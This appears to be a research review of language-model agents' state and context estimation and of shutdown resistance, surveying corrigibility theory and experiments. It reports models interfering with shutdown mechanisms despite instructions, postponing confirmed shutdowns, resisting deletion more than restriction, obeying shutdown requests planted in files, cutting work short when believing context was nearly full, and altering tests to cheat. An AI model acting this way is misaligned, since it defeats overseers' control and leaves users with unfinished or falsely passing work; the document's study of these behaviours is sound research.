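| Training plans | Block problems solved | All valid actions ranked first, blocks | All valid actions ranked first, packages |
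|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks that never revisit a state | 99% | 36% | 33% |
| Plans from planning software | 100% | 9% | 4% |

The models trained on plans from planning software solved nearly every problem but gave almost no probability to valid actions other than the one they chose. The difference between valid and invalid actions showed up in their activations but not in their outputs.

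The middle row is relevant to reversibility because a walk that never revisits a state never undoes a step, although every step in both domains can be undone. Emami and colleagues suggest that the ranking scores are lower because the training plans leave out these valid reverse moves. If so, the model learned a pattern from its training data, as happens with reversibility estimates that treat a step as permanent because no recorded agent undid it.

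An action can be valid without being reversible. A probe for validity would classify stepping onto the slope in the corridor as valid, for example. Good probe results also don't guarantee good planning. On problems with six to ten blocks, more than in training, the model trained on ordinary random walks never reached the goal, even though probes could still predict validity well from its activations.

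Huang and colleagues came closer to the question of irreversibility by probing for reachability. They showed Qwen3.5 models a candidate answer and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct. The probe was right 88% of the time on the immediate effects of an action, 71% on reachability and about 58% on action reachability. In a quarter of the reachability cases, the probe was right and the model's own judgement was wrong. The models therefore lacked some information about reachability, and their judgements did not reflect all the information they had.

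### The belief-action gap

An agent can represent its situation correctly and still act badly, like the text-game agents whose critics scored valid commands higher while their policies issued invalid ones. Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to measure this mismatch in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They placed gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal behind the door. At every step, the model was shown the whole grid as text and told whether it held the key. It then wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. Walking into a wall left it in place. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

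The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by training probes for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They read the activations at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning, then combined the results into a probability for each of the 142 possible states.

To estimate what the model values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's preferences from its choices. It assigns every state s a value g(s) such that the model's actions tend to lead to states with higher values:

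p(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σ_{a′} exp(g(T(s, a′)))

Here T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, and the sum covers all four actions. The *belief-action gap* R is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action for its estimated beliefs:

R = max over a of E[g(T(s, a))] − E[g(T(s, a_t))]

The average E covers the possible states, weighted by their estimated probabilities, and a_t is the action the model took.

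Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. From A, going right leads to a state worth 1 and going up leads to a state worth 0. From B, the values are reversed. Going right therefore has an expected value of 0.8 and going up has 0.2, so an agent that goes up has a gap of 0.6. Knowing its exact position would raise the best expected value from 0.8 to 1. This 0.2 increase is the value of perfect information, which the researchers count separately because it reflects uncertainty rather than inconsistency.

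| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Position probe exactly right | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position probe within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Key probe right | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door probe right | 100% | 88.6% |

The first two rows cover all decisions, and the probe results come from states that the probes had not seen in training. After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, although the probes could read its position less accurately. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved how the model used its information to choose actions, without making its representation of the grid more precise. The high probe scores for the key and the door before reasoning are unsurprising, since the prompt shows both facts.

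Some of the measured gap could come from poor value estimates. The value model predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

In a separate grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues used the language model's activations to fit the same kind of value model to a shortest-path planner's actions. Accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 45.4% for the language model's own actions. The activations therefore contained enough information to choose good moves, even though the language model often failed to choose them. Some of the difference is expected because the planner follows a consistent rule, while the language model's actions are partly random.

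More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked separately whether that direction was blocked, the model correctly said yes each time. But a direct question may bring out information the model did not use when it chose its move, and three cases chosen from failures don't show how often this happens.

### How the choice forms

To track how a choice developed, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. They also asked it six questions about the current state, such as whether there was a wall to the left. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move coincided with one of these answers becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one,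 all six answers were correct throughout.

The answers did give some early warning that the model would come to prefer a worse move, though not that the move would be irreversible. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict whether a good preference would turn bad within the next three sentences. Adding the model's reported beliefs raised the average precision from 0.273 to 0.334.

The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. Inserting a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct always switched the forced choice to that move when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was 95% or more, the choice switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

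Editing the activations was much less effective. Pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push. A probe at this location could predict how settled the model's choice was, but these edits did not control the move. The researchers note that other edits might work.

The experiment covers one fairly small model in simple, predictable grids, and its main grid contains no hazards. The only permanent changes there are picking up the key and opening the door, both of which the agent needs to do. A wrong move wastes a step or two, so the model is never tested on a mistake it can't undo. The researchers could test whether the gap persists at a point of no return by adding a pit to the grid, asking the model whether it could get out again, and then seeing whether it steps in.

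## Language models near the end of their context window

A language model writes one token at a time and can use only what fits in its context window. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of 200,000 to 1 million tokens for Claude models. An agent that reads files and runs programs for hours can fill a window that size, so the model's estimate of the remaining space matters.

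### Endings the model produces and endings imposed on it

The model ends a reply by producing a special end-of-text token, after which the software stops generating. Causes outside the model can also end a reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate code for each way a reply can stop, so a program can tell a finished reply from one that a limit cut off mid-sentence.

| Ending | Cause | What can follow |
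|---|---|---|
| End-of-text token | The model produces it | The reply is complete, and a new message starts another |
| Reply reaches its length limit | The developer set the limit | The developer can ask for the rest |
| End of the conversation | The user sends nothing more | The user may return, and the model gets no signal either way |
| Full context window | The text reaches the window's size | The developer can shorten the text and carry on |

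The end-of-text token works like a terminal state for a single reply. The length limit and a full context window are truncations, like the time limits in the Dreamer case. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes another truncation, a spending cap on an agent's session. A session that reaches the cap goes idle with its files and conversation intact.

A full window need not be final either. The program that runs an agent, called its harness, can replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, let the model rewrite its entire context. An ordinary model appends its output f(c) to the context c, while theirs produces the next context itself:

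ordinary model: c_{t+1} = c_t ⊕ f(c_t)

context language model: c_{t+1} = f(c_t)

The symbol ⊕ means appending. Under the second rule the context can shrink as well as grow.

To decide whether to start a long piece of work, a model needs to estimate how many tokens the work will take and how many remain. If a job takes 50,000 tokens and 80,000 remain, the model should start. It will decline the job unnecessarily if it estimates that the job will take 90,000 tokens or that only 40,000 remain.

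### What activations reveal about the length of a reply

Language models' activations contain some information about how long their replies will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted the total length of a reply before the model had written any of it. On school maths problems, its average error for Llama-3.1-8B was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. A simpler predictor that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half that improvement.

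A second probe predicted the remaining length at every token. Its average error on the same problems was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for counting down from the initial estimate. The activations therefore contain information that the model gains as it writes. In another model, Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. At comparable points without that word, it fell by 0.7 tokens. The rise could mean that the model represents more work as remaining, but Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may just be responding to the word.

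*LARFT* (2026) similarly reports that in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, activations at the first generated token predict the final length, but only from about the tenth layer onwards.

Changing the activations along the probe's direction also changed how much Llama wrote. The average reply went from 227 tokens to 155 when the researchers pushed the activations one way and to 283 when they pushed them the other way. They didn't try random directions for comparison, and the result doesn't establish that the model normally uses this estimate. They also excluded every reply that hit their limit of 1,024 tokens, so the results cover only replies that the model ended itself and don't show whether a model represents a limit imposed on it.

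### Sonnet 4.5 and the larger window

Some models receive text telling them how much of their context window is left. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets its total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update on the tokens used and remaining after each tool call. According to Anthropic, this should help the model keep working on a task until the end instead of guessing how many tokens it has left.

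In September 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left (Nolan, 2025, *'I think you're testing me'*). Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". If Cognition's agent received the usual updates, the model had the correct figure in its context and still reported a lower one.

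Cognition's workaround was to enable a window of 1 million tokens but cap use at 200,000. An agent that has used 150,000 tokens has filled 75% of the smaller window but only 15% of the larger one. Cognition said this restored normal behaviour. The model's estimate of its remaining space, previously too low, is now too high because it doesn't account for the cap. A developer therefore has to summarize or restart the work before the agent reaches the cap.

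Anthropic describes the same tendency in its own coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up early even when compaction freed room in its context window, so the harness had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with written notes about the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and the engineer who built the harness dropped the restarts.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

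*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, MIT, July 2026) examined the other estimate, the number of tokens a job will take. The study used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers could control how long a correct answer had to be. They gave six models 270 puzzles with between 2 and 12 disks and analysed 1,585 attempts.

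The researchers used a language model to search each attempt's reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. They counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model being tested gave up on the puzzle for that reason.

| Model | Share of its failures that were anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
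| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report, has one of the lowest shares. Answering a puzzle in a single reply may not trigger the behaviour that Cognition saw in long coding sessions.

To measure calibration, the researchers divided the model's estimate of an answer's length by its actual length, after limiting extreme values:

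T = estimated tokens / actual tokens

A ratio of 1 is a perfect estimate. Estimates were about 24% too high in attempts that showed context anxiety and 19% too low in attempts without it. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the estimates would be 1,240 and 810 tokens.

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that overestimating the work leads a model to give up. But they asked for the estimate after the model had answered, by showing it the solution and asking how many tokens it contained. The ratio therefore doesn't measure what the model expected when it decided whether to continue. Giving up could also produce the overestimate, if a model that wrote only part of a solution estimated the length of the whole.

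The researchers also used a regression to compare attempts by the same model at the same number of disks. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning showed context anxiety, and correct answers were 54% longer. Weak models and hard puzzles therefore can't explain the whole difference, but an attempt that was already going badly could have led to both the worried remarks and the failure. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, attempts that showed context anxiety were again less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter.

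The study describes all its puzzles as well within the models' limits, but its own figures imply that some solutions were too long for the two Claude models. A 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 4,095 moves at about 25 tokens each, or roughly 102,000 tokens, and the limit for these models was 64,000. A Claude model that declined to write out that solution had correctly represented that it would run out of tokens before finishing.

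Detecting anxiety is also difficult. Three people labelled 50 samples of reasoning and agreed only moderately (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measured against their consensus, a panel of language models missed 20% of anxious samples and wrongly flagged 21% of the others.

### Training on calmer reasoning

To remedy context anxiety, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on reasoning that showed no sign of it and led to correct solutions. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers. They also trained a control model on all reasoning that led to correct solutions, whether or not it showed context anxiety.

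| Puzzle | Anxiety rate before | Anxiety rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The training roughly halved the signs of anxiety but improved accuracy little. Out of 30 puzzles at each size, the model solved two more at 5 disks and one more at 7 disks. Training on text without worried remarks would make such remarks rarer even if the model's estimates stayed the same. The control did much worse at 5 disks, which is better evidence for the remedy. On small path-finding grids, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%, but the control reached 23.3%, so most of that gain came from training on correct solutions in general.

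### Compressing early with room to spare

Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* that newer models also act well before their window is full. They gave four models a tool for replacing parts of their history with summaries, an indicator of how full the context was, and an instruction to consider compressing only at 85%. They then removed the instruction and recorded how full the context was when each model first compressed it. The table gives medians from a task that involves searching a large collection of government documents.

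| Model | Context limit in tokens | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compressed | 16% |

GPT-6.1 Sol changed its timing less. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness compressed their context automatically. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

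Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, but it can occur without a mistaken estimate, because the indicator showed the models how much context they had left. They suggest that training taught some models to keep their context short. Kimi K3's developers, for example, penalized overly long runs.

The training method of Shao and colleagues illustrates how such a habit could form. It gives each successful run a bonus that depends on its computing cost c and the average cost c̄ of the successful runs on the same task:

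bonus = (c̄ − c) / c̄, limited to between −1 and 1

If two successful runs use 80 and 120 units, their bonuses are 0.2 and −0.2. Failed runs get no bonus, so the model can't earn one by quitting early. A model trained this way could learn to compress its context at any window size without estimating the limit. The habit can be useful, since the method raised a small model's score on a research benchmark from 28.8% to 42.5%.

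With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer at once when warned that its context was nearly full, while the other models mostly compressed their history and continued. The warning was correct, but Opus acted as if the limit were final even though it had a tool for freeing up space.

### Does a false count change behaviour?

The most direct test is to change the limit shown to a model while leaving the real limit alone. Cognition's workaround comes close to this, and it supports the idea that the apparent limit causes the shortcuts. But it was a practical fix rather than a controlled experiment, and the larger window may have changed more than the model's estimate of how much room it had left.

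Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar effect when developers give a model an advisory token budget, which the model sees as a running countdown. If the developer's program wrongly counts old messages again each time it resends them, the countdown falls too fast and the model wraps up early. Suppose an agent makes ten requests that each add 5,000 tokens to the conversation. It has used 50,000 tokens, but a program that subtracts the whole conversation every time will have deducted 275,000. With a budget of 300,000, the model would see 25,000 tokens left instead of 250,000.

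A model can also stop early when its count of remaining tokens is correct. Anthropic warns that a model may refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. That is often the right response, since a partial result with a summary is more useful than work cut off halfway.

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a blog post, describes a small experiment on Sonnet 4.5 that tested the effect of a stated token budget separately from that of a real one. When the model was told it had about 500 tokens left, although it had plenty, its written plans became 35% shorter relative to its code, but all its answers were still correct. A real limit of 250 tokens, which the model was not told about, cut off 82% of replies, and only 56% of answers were correct. The false message also told the model to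 be efficient, which could have shortened the plans by itself. The tasks were short and were scored by pattern matching, so the experiment is weak evidence about long agent sessions.

Reasonably good, though mostly informal, evidence indicates that making the context limit appear lower causes models to finish sooner, but the evidence that they give up because they overestimate the work is only correlational.

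### Whether the harm goes beyond poor work

The documented harm is mostly unfinished or hurried work, and early compression sometimes reduces accuracy. Users may not notice a shortcut if the reply sounds confident, which makes the harm worse in fields such as legal review or financial modelling.

A study of Claude's activations suggests how a shrinking token budget might lead to more serious misbehaviour. The Transmitter reports that a pattern the researchers labelled "desperate" became active when Claude recognized that it had used much of its token budget. Claude resolved to be efficient and continued with its remaining tasks. In other scenarios, the same pattern led it to cheat, for example by altering the tests for an impossible programming task. This links a shrinking budget to a pattern involved in cheating, but the cheating example did not arise from a shortage of tokens.

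The puzzle and document experiments couldn't have revealed a dangerous shortcut, because every move in the Tower of Hanoi is reversible and NVIDIA's harness kept the original text whenever a model compressed it. An agent with access to a company's files could do more damage by hurrying, for instance by skipping a backup before deleting something.

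## Language models told they will be shut down

A language model working as an agent on a computer can interfere with an attempt to switch it off, which researchers call shutdown resistance. Theorists predicted this behaviour long before language models could act on their own. Their argument applies even to an agent that correctly understands what shutdown is.

### An agent that is right about the button

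Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for finishing a task. There is a 50% chance that its operator will press a shutdown button before it finishes. The agent could disable the button first, but the delay would lower the reward for finishing to 0.9. Its world model predicts all of this correctly.

The agent's expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 if it disables it. It therefore disables the button, as it would whenever the chance of a press was above 10%. An agent whose model wrongly predicted that nobody would press the button would leave it alone, so here the faulty model produces the safer behaviour.

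This agent places no value on its own existence. It avoids shutdown only because it can't finish the task afterwards. (As the AIXI case showed, a shift in the rewards can reverse such a preference.)

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a general version of the argument, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. In it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. So an agent that meets these assumptions and still leaves the button alone must lack a preference between the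 two.

Thorstad objects that nobody in the theorem has asked the agent to stop. Operators usually have a reason for making such a request, so it gives the agent information. Suppose an agent aims to benefit its operator and believes that finishing its task will produce a benefit of 10, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster worth −1,000 instead. Carrying on is then worth about 9.9. If an urgent request to stop raises the chance of disaster to 5%, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and the agent should stop. The agent rewarded only for finishing would ignore the same request, because its objective doesn't include avoiding the disaster. The objection therefore works only for agents that care somewhat about what people want, which Thorstad considers a much weaker condition than full alignment.

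Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give another reason to expect resistance. They assume that training doesn't constrain an agent's rewards in unfamiliar situations, so every reward function that fits the training data is equally likely. If shutting down is best under one of these functions, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function under which it isn't, provided the agent discounts later rewards very little. With nine such states, each function under which shutdown is best has nine equally likely counterparts under which it isn't, so the agent has at most a 10% chance of favouring shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because trained models apply what they have learned to new situations. In Thorstad's example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

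### Compensating the agent for the ending

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

One proposal they analysed raises the value of being shut down until the agent is indifferent to it:

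U = U_task, if nobody presses the button

U = U_shutdown + (E[U_task] − E[U_shutdown]), if someone does

U_task is the ordinary reward, U_shutdown is a reward for shutting down properly, and E is the expectation given what the agent has done so far. In the example, the agent now receives a compensation of 1 if the button is pressed. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is more than the 0.9 for disabling it.

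However, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If the button is broken and repairing it would lower the reward to 0.9, the agent leaves it broken. If the designer mistakenly sets the compensation at 1.5, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a way of changing an agent's goal so that, when it accepts an update, it gets the reward it predicted it would earn if it could block the update without penalty. In a small grid, some tiles interrupted the agent through an official update channel and others did not. The agent with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents that received ordinary rewards, bonuses for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept them almost never did. In a second experiment, language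 models worked on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Telling a model that it had the transformed goal stopped it from trying to avoid shutdown in order to cheat.

### Learning as if nobody had intervened

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, change what the agent learns from an interruption rather than the value assigned to it. They treat an interruption as a period when the operator controls the agent's actions, and they want the agent to eventually learn the policy it would have learned without interruptions.

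Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action a from the reward r and the next state s′:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually followed

Suppose entering a workshop gives no reward, the best action there is worth 10, and half the time a supervisor makes the robot take an action worth 2 instead. With γ at 0.9, the estimated value of entering is 9 under Q-learning, which doesn't count the forced action. Under Sarsa it is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so a robot trained with Sarsa would prefer an unsupervised room worth 8. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The change resembles the bootstrapping that Pardo and colleagues used for time limits, since in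 both cases an outside stop doesn't change the estimated value.

The guarantee applies to interruptions after which the agent resumes its work. An agent with this guarantee also doesn't prepare for being stopped. For example, a kitchen robot would leave a pan on a hot stove when interrupted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing such effects.

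The nearest recent test for language models, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), concerns changed requests rather than shutdown. Users added to, revised or withdrew their instructions while web agents were working, and agents based on six strong models often continued with outdated assumptions. An agent can therefore handle an interruption badly without having learned to avoid interruptions.

### Comparing only runs of the same length

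Thornley's own proposal removes the agent's preference between long and short runs. The agent compares two runs only if they have the same length. In the button example, if the button is pressed, the run is short and worth 0 whatever the agent did. A long run is worth 1 if the agent left the button alone and 0.9 if the agent disabled it. Disabling the button makes no difference to the value of a short run and lowers the value of a long one by 0.1, so the agent leaves it alone.

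Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents towards this pattern. The agents collected coins in small grids and could lengthen a run by stepping on a button. The researchers measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths l:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two run lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer run scores 0. A second measure, usefulness, compares the coins collected with the maximum possible in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

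Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for good reasons. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows ten. A neutral agent chooses each run half the time and collects 5.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects ten. The neutral agent would still choose the long run only half the time if it allowed a hundred coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

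### Shutdown during a maths test

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. The models had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, they received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The study counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

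Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of trials when they were given no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate was 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished reduced its rate only to 67%. Telling it that this took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

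In the worst condition, a model interfered with shutdown 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

These results fit the button example, in which shutdown is an obstacle to the task. To test whether finality matters too, the researchers told some models they would never run again. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that this made models far more likely to disobey. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the increase as modest and limited to models that already resisted. Whichever account is right, the statement is so dramatic that it changed both the predicted ending and how much the situation resembled a story.

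### Whether ambiguous instructions explain it

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes a simpler explanation: the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. The team rebuilt the maths test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues used.

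Gemini complied 7% of the time when it was only notified of the shutdown. An advance instruction to allow shutdown raised this to 84%. Compliance reached 100% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority and that the model should still request the next problem. It stayed at 100% when the prompt added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with both prompts in all 500 runs. All three models complied when the shutdown came only after they had submitted their answers.

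The clearer prompt also included instructions on how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether as a way of accepting the shutdown, but the team's measure counted this as a failure. Some of the improvement therefore came from correcting a misunderstanding about how to comply.

Palisade Research, where Schlatter and colleagues work, replied that resistance persisted in its own tests after it clarified the instructions, so ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" (quoted in CleanTechnica). Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own, which it took as further evidence that the behaviour depends on wording.

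BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication in December 2025. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original study. With Google DeepMind's prompt, it never resisted. Seeing no resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and seeing none in 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

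Newer models show a similar pattern. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. The table lists the rates of resistance, which are best compared within a row because the rows use different measures.

| Test | Model | Notice only | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown has priority |
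|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| Schlatter and colleagues | o3 | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | – | 15% | 0% |
| Reuters, on Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 2% | – |

The effect of the instructions is strong evidence against a drive for survival that overrides everything else, but weaker evidence against the theoretical argument. An instruction can work like a penalty for interfering, and in the button example any penalty above 0.4 makes the agent leave the button alone. The penalty doesn't change the agent's prediction about shutdown, so even perfect compliance doesn't show that an instruction changed how a model represents shutdown.

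In the discussion below the Google DeepMind post, a critic similarly argued that models recognize shutdown as bad for their task but currently give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators agreed that models avoid shutdown to complete a task they have just received, but saw no evidence of a drive that carries over between tasks. If the goal comes only from the prompt, a developer can add a rule that limits it. The critic thought such rules would have to anticipate too many harmful shortcuts.

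Thorstad adds that the maths test was a single task involving no significant harm, and that much of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. Two later test suites cover many more tasks.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of real work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and see how a model responds. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and recorded sessions with developers. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

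Models failed to stop in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the developer sessions. These rates are much lower than those in the maths test, but here the models were explicitly asked to stop, whereas the maths test without an allow-shutdown instruction only announced a shutdown.

The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they planted a shutdown request in a file the agent was reading. A planted request doesn't come from the operator, so the agent should ignore it.

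| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Planted requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

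Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests without the signature check and in none with it. A tester who ran only the tests without the check could mistake caution about forged requests for shutdown resistance. Gemini's low failure rate in those tests looks less reassuring because Gemini also obeyed most of the planted requests.

Doubt about authority can't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and received confirmation. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix.

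The models' responses to different wordings of the request give some indication of how they interpreted shutdown. Failures were rarest when the request said the team had cancelled the task, which leaves nothing to finish. Without the signature check, failures were most common when the request cited a nearly exhausted token budget, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi answered one such request by writing that it needed to apply its fix quickly. It treated the order to stop as a deadline, much like the models that hurried when their context window seemed nearly full.

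On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% near the end, where more responses cited the nearly finished work as a reason. In about half of all SWE-bench failures, the model gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench, failures were most frequent around the middle and fell to 1.9% near the end, so being close to finishing doesn't explain the failures in general.

### Deletion compared with restriction

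In the *SURVAIVAL* tests of November 2026, Zhang and colleagues had agents make decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand work to a replacement or report their own faults. A simulated person raised a problem, the agent learned through its tools how solving it would affect the agent, and the person then let the agent decide. The benchmark has 142 scenarios, and the researchers ran 6,944 episodes with 15 models.

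Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of episodes. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this behaviour can be interpreted more mildly. In 43% of its cases, Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable even though the person had delegated it.

The most relevant comparison is between permanent deletion and a restricted mode that preserved the agents' data and configuration. In the controlled scenarios, agents blocked the intended outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion and in 12% when they faced the restricted mode. The share of episodes in which agents gave their own fate as the reason fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they gave the task stayed at 12%.

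Other changes had the opposite pattern. For example, making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases that cited the task but left those that cited the agent's fate unchanged. This contrast is the best evidence so far that some models respond to shutdown as something final and not only as an obstacle to the task. However, none of the changes made much difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

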